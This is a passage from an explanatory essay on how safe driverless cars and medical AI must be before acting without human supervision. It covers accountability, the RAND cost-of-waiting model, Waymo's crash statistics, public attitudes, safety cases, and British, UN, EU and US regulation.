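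Another option is to divide the job between the AI and the human. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI questioned simulated patients by text but had to leave individual medical advice to a doctor, who reviewed the case later. The reviewing doctors strongly preferred its consultations to those of human clinicians working under the same restrictions. This is encouraging, but a simulation can't show whether real patients would be safer. Unlike a driver at 40 miles per hour, the doctor could take her time reviewing the case.

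Remote staff for driverless cars get some of the same benefit. They don't have to watch an empty road for hours, because the car contacts them when it needs advice. This works only if the car detects that it needs help and can wait safely for an answer. If it classifies a closed lane as open, for example, it won't request help. Staff can also give a wrong answer, as one worker did about the school bus in Austin.

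Requests for help may also arrive all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs a minute of help every two hours. About eight cars need help at any moment, so 20 workers can easily cope. But if a power failure means 600 cars need help at once, the last one waits about half an hour.

### Who answers for the errors?

There are still good reasons to involve a human. One is that she may spot a rare but decisive fact, as in Meehl's broken-leg case. But that only justifies letting her stop the AI when she spots such a fact, not asking her to reconsider every result.

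People also want someone to be accountable when a machine causes harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that a human with little real control can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame for looking at her phone, but Uber had chosen to leave one person alone with a monotonous job, and the safety board criticised the company for failing to guard against predictable inattention.

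Doctors could end up in a similar position. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect doctors to review and take responsibility for every output, even though the models can't reliably flag uncertain ones. A doctor who has a minute to check each scan and sees only the AI's conclusion can do little more than agree with it.

A regulator can hold the company responsible by fining it or suspending its service, without requiring a person to approve every decision. If a hospital relies on a supervisor, it should test whether she helps. For example, it can mix old scans with known answers into her work, include wrong AI readings with some of them, and count how many errors she catches and how many correct readings she overturns. If she catches very few errors, the hospital shouldn't present her as a safeguard, and it or the developer should answer for most of the errors she misses.

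## How much better than a human should the AI have to be?

An official who doesn't want a supervisor in every car has to decide how well the cars must drive without one. Proposed thresholds range from slightly better than the average human driver to nearly perfect. The table shows what each would mean if every car in the United States only just met it, starting from about 40,000 road deaths a year. A car k times as safe as a human driver reduces deaths per mile by a fraction of 1 − 1/k, so "five times as safe" and "80 percent safer" mean the same thing.

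| Threshold | Fewer deaths per mile | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better than the average driver | 10% | 36,000 |
| As good as a careful and competent driver | 50% (a guess) | 20,000 |
| Four to five times as safe as average | 75–80% | 8,000 to 10,000 |
| Ten times as safe | 90% | 4,000 |
| A hundred times as safe | 99% | 400 |

The figure for careful drivers is a guess because nobody knows how many miles careful people drive. Even so, *Ten Times Safer* (2026), an article by the transport writer Andrew Miller in the newsletter Changing Lanes, calls "competent and careful" the dominant standard for regulating driverless cars.

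Replacing average drivers with an AI ten times as safe would save 36,000 lives a year, and making the AI a hundred times as safe would save another 3,600. Waiting a long time for that second improvement before making the switch could easily lead to more deaths than the improvement would prevent.

### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument against a high threshold is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared letting people buy driverless cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer, which they called nearly perfect. They examined 500 possible futures, and waiting did not save lives in the long term in any of them. The effect of waiting ranged from little difference to more than half a million additional deaths.

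The model behind these numbers is simple. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what the user has to supply, including how quickly driverless cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, how much extra travel they cause, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model doesn't predict any of this. It only calculates the deaths that would follow. If driverless cars cause no extra travel, the number of lives saved in a year is

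D × s × g

where D is the number of deaths there would be without the cars, s is their share of all miles, and g is how much safer they are. Cars that are 10 percent safer and drive 1 percent of the miles would save 40 of 40,000 lives, so a small advantage hardly matters until the cars are common.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures for self-driving cars. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. They become 90 percent safer by 2035, drive 80 percent of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars drive 80 percent of all miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

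### What the estimate depends on

A rough calculation shows where the difference between these two futures comes from. If 40,000 people would die on the roads every year without driverless cars, and the cars' share of miles and their safety both rise at constant rates, early release saves about 840,000 lives by 2070 and late release about 430,000. That is nearly the same ratio as RAND's.

Kalra and Groves emphasised that driverless cars improve by meeting varied roads and weather, so a large fleet should improve faster than a small one. But in the rough version, early release saves more lives even without this faster learning. If the early cars stay only 10 percent safer until 2040 and then receive the same software as the late ones, early release still saves about 740,000 more lives. This is mainly because driverless cars already cover 40 percent of all miles when the better software arrives.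 The result depends on owners being able to upgrade their old cars, and on people not adopting proven cars much faster than RAND assumed. If people adopted proven cars over 15 years instead of 30, late release would save about 650,000 more lives than early release.

RAND also thought it implausible that the cars could improve quickly without widespread use. Waymo's record since then suggests they can, at least on city streets. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, put American driving in 2024 at 3.3 trillion miles. At that rate, Americans drive as far in about 43 minutes as Waymo's cars have ever driven without a human driver. Waymo needed public roads to get this good, but not millions of cars. A strict threshold today would therefore do more harm by leaving people to drive miles that safer cars could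 have covered than by slowing the software's progress.

An early disaster could reverse RAND's result. Kalra said that a backlash might stop the whole industry, which could cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Suppose, in the rough version, that a disaster in 2025 takes the early cars off the road until 2050, when they return 90 percent safer and people adopt them at the faster pace. Early release then saves only about 195,000 lives by 2070, less than half as many as late release. Assuming late release carries no such risk, waiting saves more lives on average only if the chance of this backlash is above about 63 percent.

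That is a high bar, and the backlashes so far have been narrower. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 and Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian in 2023 seriously damaged those companies' programmes, but Waymo kept growing. Nobody knows how the public would react if one software fault killed dozens of people in a week.

Medical Xpress (2017) quoted Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, who called RAND's analysis "deeply speculative" because there was no agreement on how to compare automated cars with human drivers. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said this did not influence the report. The assumptions matter more than the authors' motives because anyone can redo the arithmetic with other numbers.

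### Ten times safer on average, never worse anywhere

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, a group that bereaved and injured families founded in 2014, published a much stricter proposal. *Safety First, Always* sets out a "Gain & Guard Rule" that a company would have to satisfy before full commercial deployment. For the "gain" part, the company must show at least a tenfold reduction in rates of deaths, injuries and crashes, averaged over all the operational design domains in which it has permission to drive, with more weight on the domains where its cars drive more. For the "guard" part, none of these rates may be higher than the human rate in any single domain.

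The guard is needed because an AI can be safer than humans on average but more dangerous in one domain. Suppose a fleet drives 98 percent of its miles by day, when it has 0.1 crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3. At night, the fleet has 9 and human drivers have 6. The fleet passes the first test because it is 11 times as safe on average, but it fails the second because it is 50 percent more dangerous at night. The company could stop running the fleet at night until it fixed the problem.

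But the guard compares places and conditions, so a fleet could satisfy it everywhere while shifting risk from passengers to pedestrians. The framework deals with part of this problem separately. According to Changing Lanes, it would require companies to show that their cars detect people equally well regardless of skin tone, age, body type or use of a mobility device.

A company that isn't ten times as safe could still use public roads. The framework has five stages, from simulation to full deployment, and regulators decide when a company moves up. Changing Lanes gives example thresholds of twice and four times as safe for supervised pilot projects. Families for Safe Streets' *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026) lists Phil Koopman and Miller among its contributors, so Miller's praise for the rule isn't independent, as he acknowledges.

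Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, wants the minimum to rise eventually to a hundred times as safe. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), he argues that flying is safe because governments insist on preventing disasters before they happen. But airlines carried passengers long before they reached today's standard. In *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026), Bauranov reports 10 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. Each tenfold improvement took about twenty years, and Bauranov credits attention from across the industry, including investigations and confidential reports of near misses. This history supports the group's demand for independent crash investigations better than its demand for a tenfold advantage before full deployment.

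### Does Waymo pass?

Miller wrote that at least one company had already reached the proposed minimum. He cited Waymo's figures at the time, which showed 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes of any kind. Only the reduction in serious-injury crashes is at least tenfold.

In the latest figures, Waymo had 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, making it about 20 times as safe by that measure (1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20). It had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries of any kind, making it only about 5.6 times as safe. To meet a standard of 10 times as safe, it would have needed to have no more than 102 injury crashes instead of about 183. In the IIHS study, which also counted crashes that only damaged property, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes, making it about three times as safe.

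Even the serious-injury result is uncertain, since the confidence interval of 85 to 99 percent means that Waymo could be anywhere from about 7 to 100 times as safe. To show a tenfold improvement on the national human rate of fatal crashes, a company would need to drive almost 2 billion miles without one, and Waymo has already had at least two. A fleet that was ten times as safe would have had only about a 7 percent chance of two or more over Waymo's mileage. The fatal-crash record is therefore no evidence that Waymo meets the tenfold standard, and only weak evidence that it falls short, because there have been so few crashes and the only benchmark is national.

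Read literally, the rule would keep Waymo at the four-times stage. If that stopped the company from expanding, there would be about 310 more injury crashes, about 20 of them serious, for every 100 million miles that people drove in place of Waymo's cars. The extra safety margin wouldn't protect those people. Families for Safe Streets could avoid this by changing the rule to let a fleet at that stage keep growing while regulators monitor it, and to require the tenfold margin by a later deadline.

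### Why "never worse" is hard to measure

Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles and regulators divide these into 200 domains of a million miles each, such as one district on wet nights. At Waymo's rate, about two of the domains would have a serious crash by chance. In each of those, the fleet would appear nearly five times as dangerous as human drivers, who average 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A fleet that was actually twice as dangerous as human drivers in one domain would have a 66 percent chance of driving its million miles there without a serious crash. Testing each domain separately would therefore fail good fleets because of bad luck and miss some bad ones.

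Death rates are even harder to compare. At the national human rate, a company would need to drive about 195 million miles without a fatal crash in each domain to show that it was no worse than human drivers there. Miller points out that safer cars make this problem worse because they have even fewer crashes to count.

Miller proposes judging small domains by more frequent events, such as injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations. This is practical, since about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a fleet has them no more often than human drivers in Waymo's cities. The framework already includes penalties for repeated violations, such as passing stopped school buses, even if nobody gets hurt. But minor crashes are an imperfect guide to deadly ones, which more often involve pedestrians or a single vehicle.

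Miller also wants states to agree on a list of domains and on minimum amounts of data before the results come in. Otherwise a critic could define a domain narrowly around one crash, and a company could hide a bad district by merging it with a good one. Until a domain has enough data, regulators would have to rely on similar domains and on tests. They should be stricter where there is a specific reason to expect trouble, such as roadworks, than where a crash has merely raised the rate in a small sample.

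### What the public asks for

Surveys suggest that most people want the AI to be more than slightly better than a human. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China whether risks of different sizes, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, were acceptable. Some participants judged human driving and others judged self-driving cars. For an equal share of each group to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human driving. The researchers calculated this figure from the two groups' answers and did not ask participants to name one.

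Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, got a similar result for deaths in South Korea. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

The 2019 survey also found that half of the participants wanted self-driving cars to be about a hundred times safer than today's roads. This figure reflects attitudes to road risk more than attitudes to AI. In the Chinese data, the highest death rate that half the participants would accept from human drivers was about a ninetieth of the actual rate, yet people in China travel by road every day. The fourfold to fivefold ratio better measures how much more safety people demand from a machine than from a human.

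Many people also compare a self-driving car with themselves. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The median answer was 66 percent. Participants who rated their own driving higher demanded safer self-driving cars. Only 11 percent of participants would ride in one that was 10 percent safer than the average driver.

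On average, people in this survey rated themselves 63 percent safer than the average driver. A representative group of drivers can't be that much safer than the average of all drivers, assuming they drive similar distances. Most drivers can still be safer than average if a few crash much more often. For example, if 90 of 100 drivers have half a crash each per decade and the other ten have 5.5 each, the average is one, and 90 percent of drivers have half that many. The question didn't let people say they were worse than average, which raised the figure, but only 7 percent rated themselves less than 10 percent better. Shariff and colleagues also tried to correct people's inflated views of their own driving, and found them hard to change.

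More recent figures measure attitudes rather than thresholds. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) reports that 13 percent of American drivers would trust a self-driving car and 61 percent would be afraid of one. It adds that the vast majority of Americans have never ridden in or even seen one, so their answers could change as the cars become more common.

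### After people see a machine make a mistake

People may also hold mistakes against a machine more than against a person. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, after experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. In one task, participants bet on either an algorithm or a human to predict how well business students would do. Those who had watched the algorithm make predictions, including wrong ones, were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Even participants who had seen it do better than the human were less likely to bet on it, so they gave up money to avoid it.

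The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail, so this needn't contradict the earlier finding of aversion. People may start out trusting algorithms and then lose that trust too quickly when they see mistakes.

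The finding about adjustments is hard to apply to driverless cars, because a car whose steering the passenger can adjust is no longer driverless. It also comes from forecasting and may not apply to riding in a taxi. Shariff and colleagues asked some participants about a self-driving car and others about a human ride-hailing driver with a known safety record. When either was 75 or 90 percent safer than average, people were more willing to ride with the human. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese students accepted less risk from a self-driving taxi than from an equally safe human driver because they trusted it less. Fear didn't explain the difference, so better evidence might help more than reassurance.

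Reacting strongly to one mistake is sometimes reasonable. If a Waymo passes a stopped school bus, every car with the same software may do it too, whereas we learn little about other drivers when a human does it. But a mistake that the company's crash rate already includes, such as an ordinary rear-end collision, shouldn't change anyone's mind much. The participants who abandoned the better algorithm had seen both its results and the human's, but they still chose the human, who made larger errors.

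### Which demands are reasonable?

Pedestrians can fairly object that nobody asked them before putting driverless cars on their streets, though they weren't asked about human drivers either. If driverless cars are half as likely to hit them, a ban would leave them with a larger risk that they also didn't choose. The objection supports a rule like the guard, under which nobody's risk goes up, but not a requirement that the cars be ten times safer on average.

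A driver who values driving or is safer than the software has a good reason to keep control of her own car. That doesn't entitle her to keep other people out of safer cars. Loss of control also can't fully explain how much people demand of driverless cars, because passengers don't control a taxi with a human driver either.

A driver who is safer than average should compare the car's crash rate with her own, but her record is weak evidence of how safe she is. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year has an injury crash about once every twenty years, and an average driver would have a 37 percent chance of going that long without one. A driver's habits, such as whether she speeds or looks at her phone, are better evidence.

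Doubt about company data is the best reason for a margin. Suppose an official wants the cars to be at least as safe as careful drivers, who she thinks crash half as often as average. She also worries that the published comparison could exaggerate the cars' advantage by a factor of 1.5. She should then require the cars to measure 2 × 1.5, or three, times as safe as the average driver. If outside checks of the data removed this worry, twice as safe would be enough. Waymo's cars meet the stricter requirement for injuries, at 5.6 times as safe. The figure of three depends on her guesses, but she can defend and revise each guess, which is harder to do with a round number such as ten.

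Requiring the AI to be many times safer than a human doesn't help if the company doesn't publish its mileage. IIHS says that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, and Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, call independent oversight and access to data essential. Regulators could require both now, and that would lead to far fewer deaths than keeping a safer fleet small.

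The two sides also agree more than their slogans suggest. In RAND testimony to Congress in February 2017, nine months before *The Enemy of Good* came out, Kalra recommended letting more driverless cars onto the roads as they met increasingly strict safety criteria. Families for Safe Streets supports a similar staged approach. The two sides mainly disagree about how good a car must be before a company can deploy it everywhere.

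In medicine, an AI may not have to be better than a human. The Swedish mammography trial only had to rule out a 20 percent rise in interval cancers, and the retinopathy program didn't have to beat eye specialists. Suppose 100 people have retinopathy, but only half of them would see a specialist. A specialist who detects 95 percent of cases would find about 48. A program that detects 87 percent would find 87 if all 100 people took the test at their family doctor's office.

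## What must be shown before an AI may act alone?

An official who has decided how safe driverless cars should be still has to find out whether one company's cars are that safe. None of the main regulators does this by demanding a certain crash rate. Britain, the European Union and the United Nations all compare automated cars with human drivers in their rules or draft rules, but they rely mainly on tests, audits and a written argument for the cars' safety. American federal law requires no such comparison for driverless cars. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually compares a new AI with an earlier device instead of with a doctor.

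### Two tests that can disagree

One test is positive risk balance, the German ethics commission's 2017 condition that automated cars do less harm overall than human drivers. The commission thought society could accept the accidents that engineers can't prevent if the cars met this condition. Koopman and Wagner note that people usually define this test in terms of deaths. They would rather count injuries too, and perhaps property damage.

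Railway engineers have an older rule of this kind called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) lists it among the rules that other industries use to decide what risk is acceptable. A new railway system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, so the benchmark rises as railways improve. If a city applied this rule to robotaxis, it would compare a newcomer with Waymo. A fleet with half the injury crash rate of human drivers would fail, because its rate would still be nearly three times Waymo's. That would be too strict if the newcomer's cars would mostly replace human drivers.

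The other common test is the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines an unreasonable risk roughly as one that is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards, and its definition doesn't mention human drivers.

A fleet can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a driverless fleet has 50 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Ten of the 50 happen because the cars misread one kind of traffic light, a fault the company could fix in a week but hasn't. The fleet has a positive risk balance, but those ten crashes come from an unreasonable risk. Now suppose another company's automated vans have 24 crashes where the delivery drivers they replaced would have had 20. Investigators find no fault that a careful developer should have foreseen or could have fixed at a reasonable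 cost. The vans might pass the second test, but they fail the first because they do more harm than the drivers did.

European law blurs this distinction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. By that definition, the delivery vans pose an unreasonable risk but the fleet with the traffic-light fault doesn't. The regulation partly makes up for this by also setting tests for particular situations.

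### The safety case

Whichever test a regulator uses, a company needs some way to show that its cars pass before they have driven enough miles to prove it. One way is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Cieslik and colleagues divide a safety case into a goal (or claim), an argument and evidence. The company breaks each large claim into smaller ones until it can measure whether each is true.

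For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its cars don't pass stopped school buses. It could argue that the cars recognise the buses, detect the flashing lights and stay put until the lights go off, and offer simulations, closed-track tests and road recordings as evidence. An independent reviewer would then look for gaps, such as whether the car still waits when it calculates that it is blocking the bus, or when a remote worker wrongly tells it that the lights are off, both situations in which Waymo's cars have failed.

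Those questions are easy to ask now, but a reviewer might not have thought of them in 2024. The company also writes the case itself, so it may choose evidence that supports what it already believes. A reviewer who only checks that the document is complete won't catch this.

Even a very large test programme can miss rare dangers. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer of self-driving cars that simulates 10 billion miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and then test-drives 10 million real miles. A dangerous situation that comes up once in 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the recordings and a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the test drives. If there are 50 such situations, about 18 will be missing from the recordings, but a fleet on the road will meet one of the 50 every 2 million miles on average.

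Koopman and Wagner would therefore let a company start if the evidence gives a reasonable expectation of safety and the company keeps checking its safety case against what happens on the road. They want it to track near misses and other warning signs, each tied to a claim in the case. For example, a taxi driving past a stopped school bus would count against the claim about buses even if no child was near. They also warn companies not to lower their release standards on the grounds that an update can fix any bugs later.

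### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain's transport secretary can authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. The Act also requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which the secretary must consider when deciding. According to the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would have been without these cars. The cars could meet the first aim but not the second if they led people to travel much more.

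The government published draft principles in June 2026, with a 9 September deadline for comments (CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The principles still appear to be a draft, and the full scheme isn't yet running because the government aims to have the detailed regulations ready by the second half of 2027 (UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*).

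British courts already judge human drivers against the "careful and competent" standard, which is higher than average driving. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported using it for automated cars and 39 percent opposed it. Some opponents thought it was too low for a machine. The government replied in 2026 that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured, and that demanding one would delay the cars and their benefits.

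The government also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. No company runs a large driverless fleet in Britain, so the trials there won't soon produce enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Human crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have recorded crashes unreliably. The secretary also has to decide before the cars have a crash record to compare.

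Under the draft, the secretary would instead look at how a car behaves. The ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to emergency services. The government reasons that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers are. The public seems to think similarly, since people in six government workshops tended to describe good driving as a set of behaviours.

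This reasoning works better for people than for software. An examiner who watches a learner for 40 minutes can assume a lot about her, for example that she won't mistake a child in a costume for a traffic cone. Koopman and Wagner point out that driving tests rely on long experience of how people develop judgement, and that no comparable test exists for an automated car. A car could show all ten behaviours in every test and still have a rare fault that no human driver would have. The annual report the Act requires on the fleet's performance is therefore an essential check.

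Two of the draft principles address problems with comparing self-driving cars to human drivers. Under the first, which addresses risk transfer, cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under the second, companies that make such comparisons should use human data that comes from similar places and circumstances and represents British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's published comparison wouldn't meet this requirement, because its human benchmark is American and includes drunk drivers.

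### The United Nations and European rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They cover automation levels 3 to 5. Countries that adopt UN Regulation No. 185 will recognise each other's approvals, so a company won't have to seek approval again in each one. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries outside that system, such as the United States and Canada. It has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains for Canada.

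Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected this to take about a month.

The regulation requires cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. A manufacturer must submit a safety case, let auditors examine how it manages safety, and show that its simulations are credible. After release, it must monitor the cars and report on their performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely on these measures more than on strict tests with pass marks. The cars also can't use software that changes itself while driving, so the system on the road should be the one the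 authorities examined, at least until the company updates it.

Manufacturers may end up applying the human standard in different ways. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal that each manufacturer should explain its approach, which could be a list of behaviours or a comparison with a "reference driver". An earlier UN rule, for cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, includes a reference driver that Japan proposed, a mathematical model of a competent and careful person. Engineers put this model into a simulated emergency, and if it avoids the crash, the automated car should too. This makes the standard precise, but only for the emergencies that engineers have simulated.

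The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and these do contain some pass marks. One is for when another vehicle cuts in front. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

T = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

where v is how much faster the automated car is going and β is its maximum braking, usually 6 metres per second squared. The car has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. If it is going 50 km/h faster than the other vehicle, T is 1.41 seconds. A person who took 1.5 seconds to react, which is the time the rules assume for drivers approaching a junction, would need about 2.8 seconds. On this manoeuvre, the car has to do considerably better than such a driver.

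A footnote in the rules also suggests a statistical target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. The target is only a guide, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it rules out unreasonable risk.

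European regulators limit the damage from a mistaken approval by capping the number of cars. A company can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year, according to the text quoted by Europalov. At that rate, Waymo would need three years to register a fleet the size of its American one. In March 2026, the Commission removed this limit for cars that park themselves in designated car parks (Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026)), where speeds are low. Each country also keeps the right to decide how approved vehicles may operate on its roads.

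### Self-certification in the United States

American car manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, without waiting for NHTSA's approval. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none tests whether software can drive. NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, but it generally has to find the defect after the cars are on the road, relying partly on crash reports that companies must file.

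States therefore make most of the decisions about whether a driverless fleet may start. California requires permits from two agencies, one for the cars and one for carrying passengers, and Nevada caps the number of cars. A state can suspend a permit or restrict it to certain roads, as California did with freeways. State control lets officials respond to local problems, but a company can begin in whichever state requires the least evidence.

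Two bills before Congress would require safety cases but use different tests. The SELF DRIVE Act, which would cover driverless vehicles in general, would require a safety case showing that they don't pose unreasonable risks, according to a summary by LegiPlex. PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* adds that companies would have to prepare one for each version of the driving system before selling it. The bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles, and a House subcommittee approved it in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026)).

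The other bill covers trucks and buses that cross state lines. Its safety case would have to show that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven one, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The bill would also require a human operator on board any vehicle that mainly carries children or transports certain hazardous materials. Despite the paper's title, only a committee had passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2.

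Neither bill appears to have become law. In October 2026, Aued wrote in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* that cities and states were "filling the void" and that the federal government needed to step in. If Congress passed the SELF DRIVE Act, its effect would depend heavily on who checked the safety cases. If state permits were replaced with documents that nobody outside the company examined closely, regulators would have less control than they have now.

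### How the FDA clears medical AI

The FDA, unlike NHTSA, reviews most medical AI before companies can sell it. By 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, mostly through 510(k) clearance. The company picks a similar device already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and shows that its own is at least as safe and effective for the same purpose. As in the railway rule, the benchmark is an existing system.

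But the benchmark can fall over time if each comparison allows a small margin of error. Suppose a program finds 90 percent of tumours, and the FDA accepts a successor that finds 88 percent because the difference is within the margin. If each later program uses the one before it as its predicate and also loses 2 percentage points, the sixth could find only 80 percent without any program failing its comparison. A comparison with doctors, or with the first program, would reveal the decline.

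If a low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, the company can make a "De Novo" request, as the maker of the retinopathy program IDx-DR did. The FDA then decides what evidence that kind of device needs, and later devices can use the first as their predicate. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective. An autonomous surgical robot would probably need this approval.

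The FDA does ask for a comparison with clinicians when the device's purpose is to help them. For software that marks suspicious areas on a scan and helps to diagnose them, it generally wants a study showing that the same doctors read scans better with the AI than without it. Like the MASAI trial, such a study tests the human and AI together, and clearance as an assistant does not permit a program to work alone.

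Updates are a problem for this system because a company would normally need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks companies to describe the changes they intend to make, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. A company with an approved plan can make those changes without a new review, but needs one for anything outside the plan.

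For example, the maker of a mammography program could plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan might allow a release only if the new version still finds at least 85 percent of cancers and clears at least 90 percent of healthy women in a test on images it didn't train on. Those images should include cancers that radiologists had missed, because the newer version of Transpara did better only on cancers that radiologists had found.

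Congress also decided that a later device can use only the version the FDA originally reviewed as its predicate, not one updated under such a plan. This stops a series of unreviewed changes from becoming the new benchmark, but it also means a competitor doesn't have to match any improvements.

Change plans would suit driverless cars too. A company and its regulator could agree in advance which updates the company may install by itself, such as new maps of familiar streets, and which need approval, such as a new way of predicting what other road users will do. The update behind Waymo's school-bus failures would have needed approval under such a plan. However, a review might not have caught the fault, and requiring approval for all such updates would also delay repairs.

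### The regimes compared

| | Human benchmark | Evidence before release | Reporting afterwards | Power to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (not yet fully in force) | Careful and competent driver | Technical approval, then a test of safe and legal driving | Annual government report on the fleet | Transport secretary can suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| UN Regulation 185 (pending) | Competent and careful driver | Safety case, audit and tests | Continuous monitoring and reports by the manufacturer | Left to national authorities |
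| European Union | Human-driven vehicle in a comparable service | Safety documents, audit and tests of set situations | Reports by the manufacturer | National authorities can restrict or withdraw approval |
| US driverless cars | None in federal law | Self-certification, plus a permit in some states | Crash reports to NHTSA | NHTSA can order recalls, and states can suspend permits |
| US medical AI | Usually an earlier device, sometimes doctors without the AI | FDA review of test results | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | FDA can order a company to stop distributing a dangerous device |

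Britain and the UN set a human benchmark but don't expect companies to prove statistically that they meet it before release. The United States has by far the most driverless miles, yet its federal rules don't require companies to compare their cars with human drivers. The British approach is easier to defend for a new company, which has no record to compare. Once a fleet has driven as far as Waymo's, a regulator has no good reason to ignore how its record compares with that of human drivers, and should make the company update its safety case with that comparison.

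Regulators also need exposure data for this. Like NHTSA, the FDA lacks these data, since it receives reports of harm but not the number of patients scanned. Missed diagnoses are especially hard to count, because a tumour may be found years later and nobody may connect the miss with the software.

The power to suspend matters most where the evidence before release was limited. If a regulator grants a company permission based on an argument, it should be able to withdraw that permission when an important part of the argument turns out to be false, without waiting for the injury rate to rise. It can withdraw permission only for the affected uses, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets.

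## Why does a low error rate say less about a general-purpose AI?

Premise 1 of the comparative argument, that someone can state beforehand what the AI will do and under which conditions, fails for general-purpose AI. Officials can divide driving into separate uses, which is why California could bar Waymo from freeways and leave its cars on city streets. But nobody can list every use of a large language model, which might draft a complaint to a landlord, explain a rash or write a small program. This weakens most of the other premises too, because an error count, a human benchmark and a record of past use each apply to a particular task.

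### A test is not a sample of use

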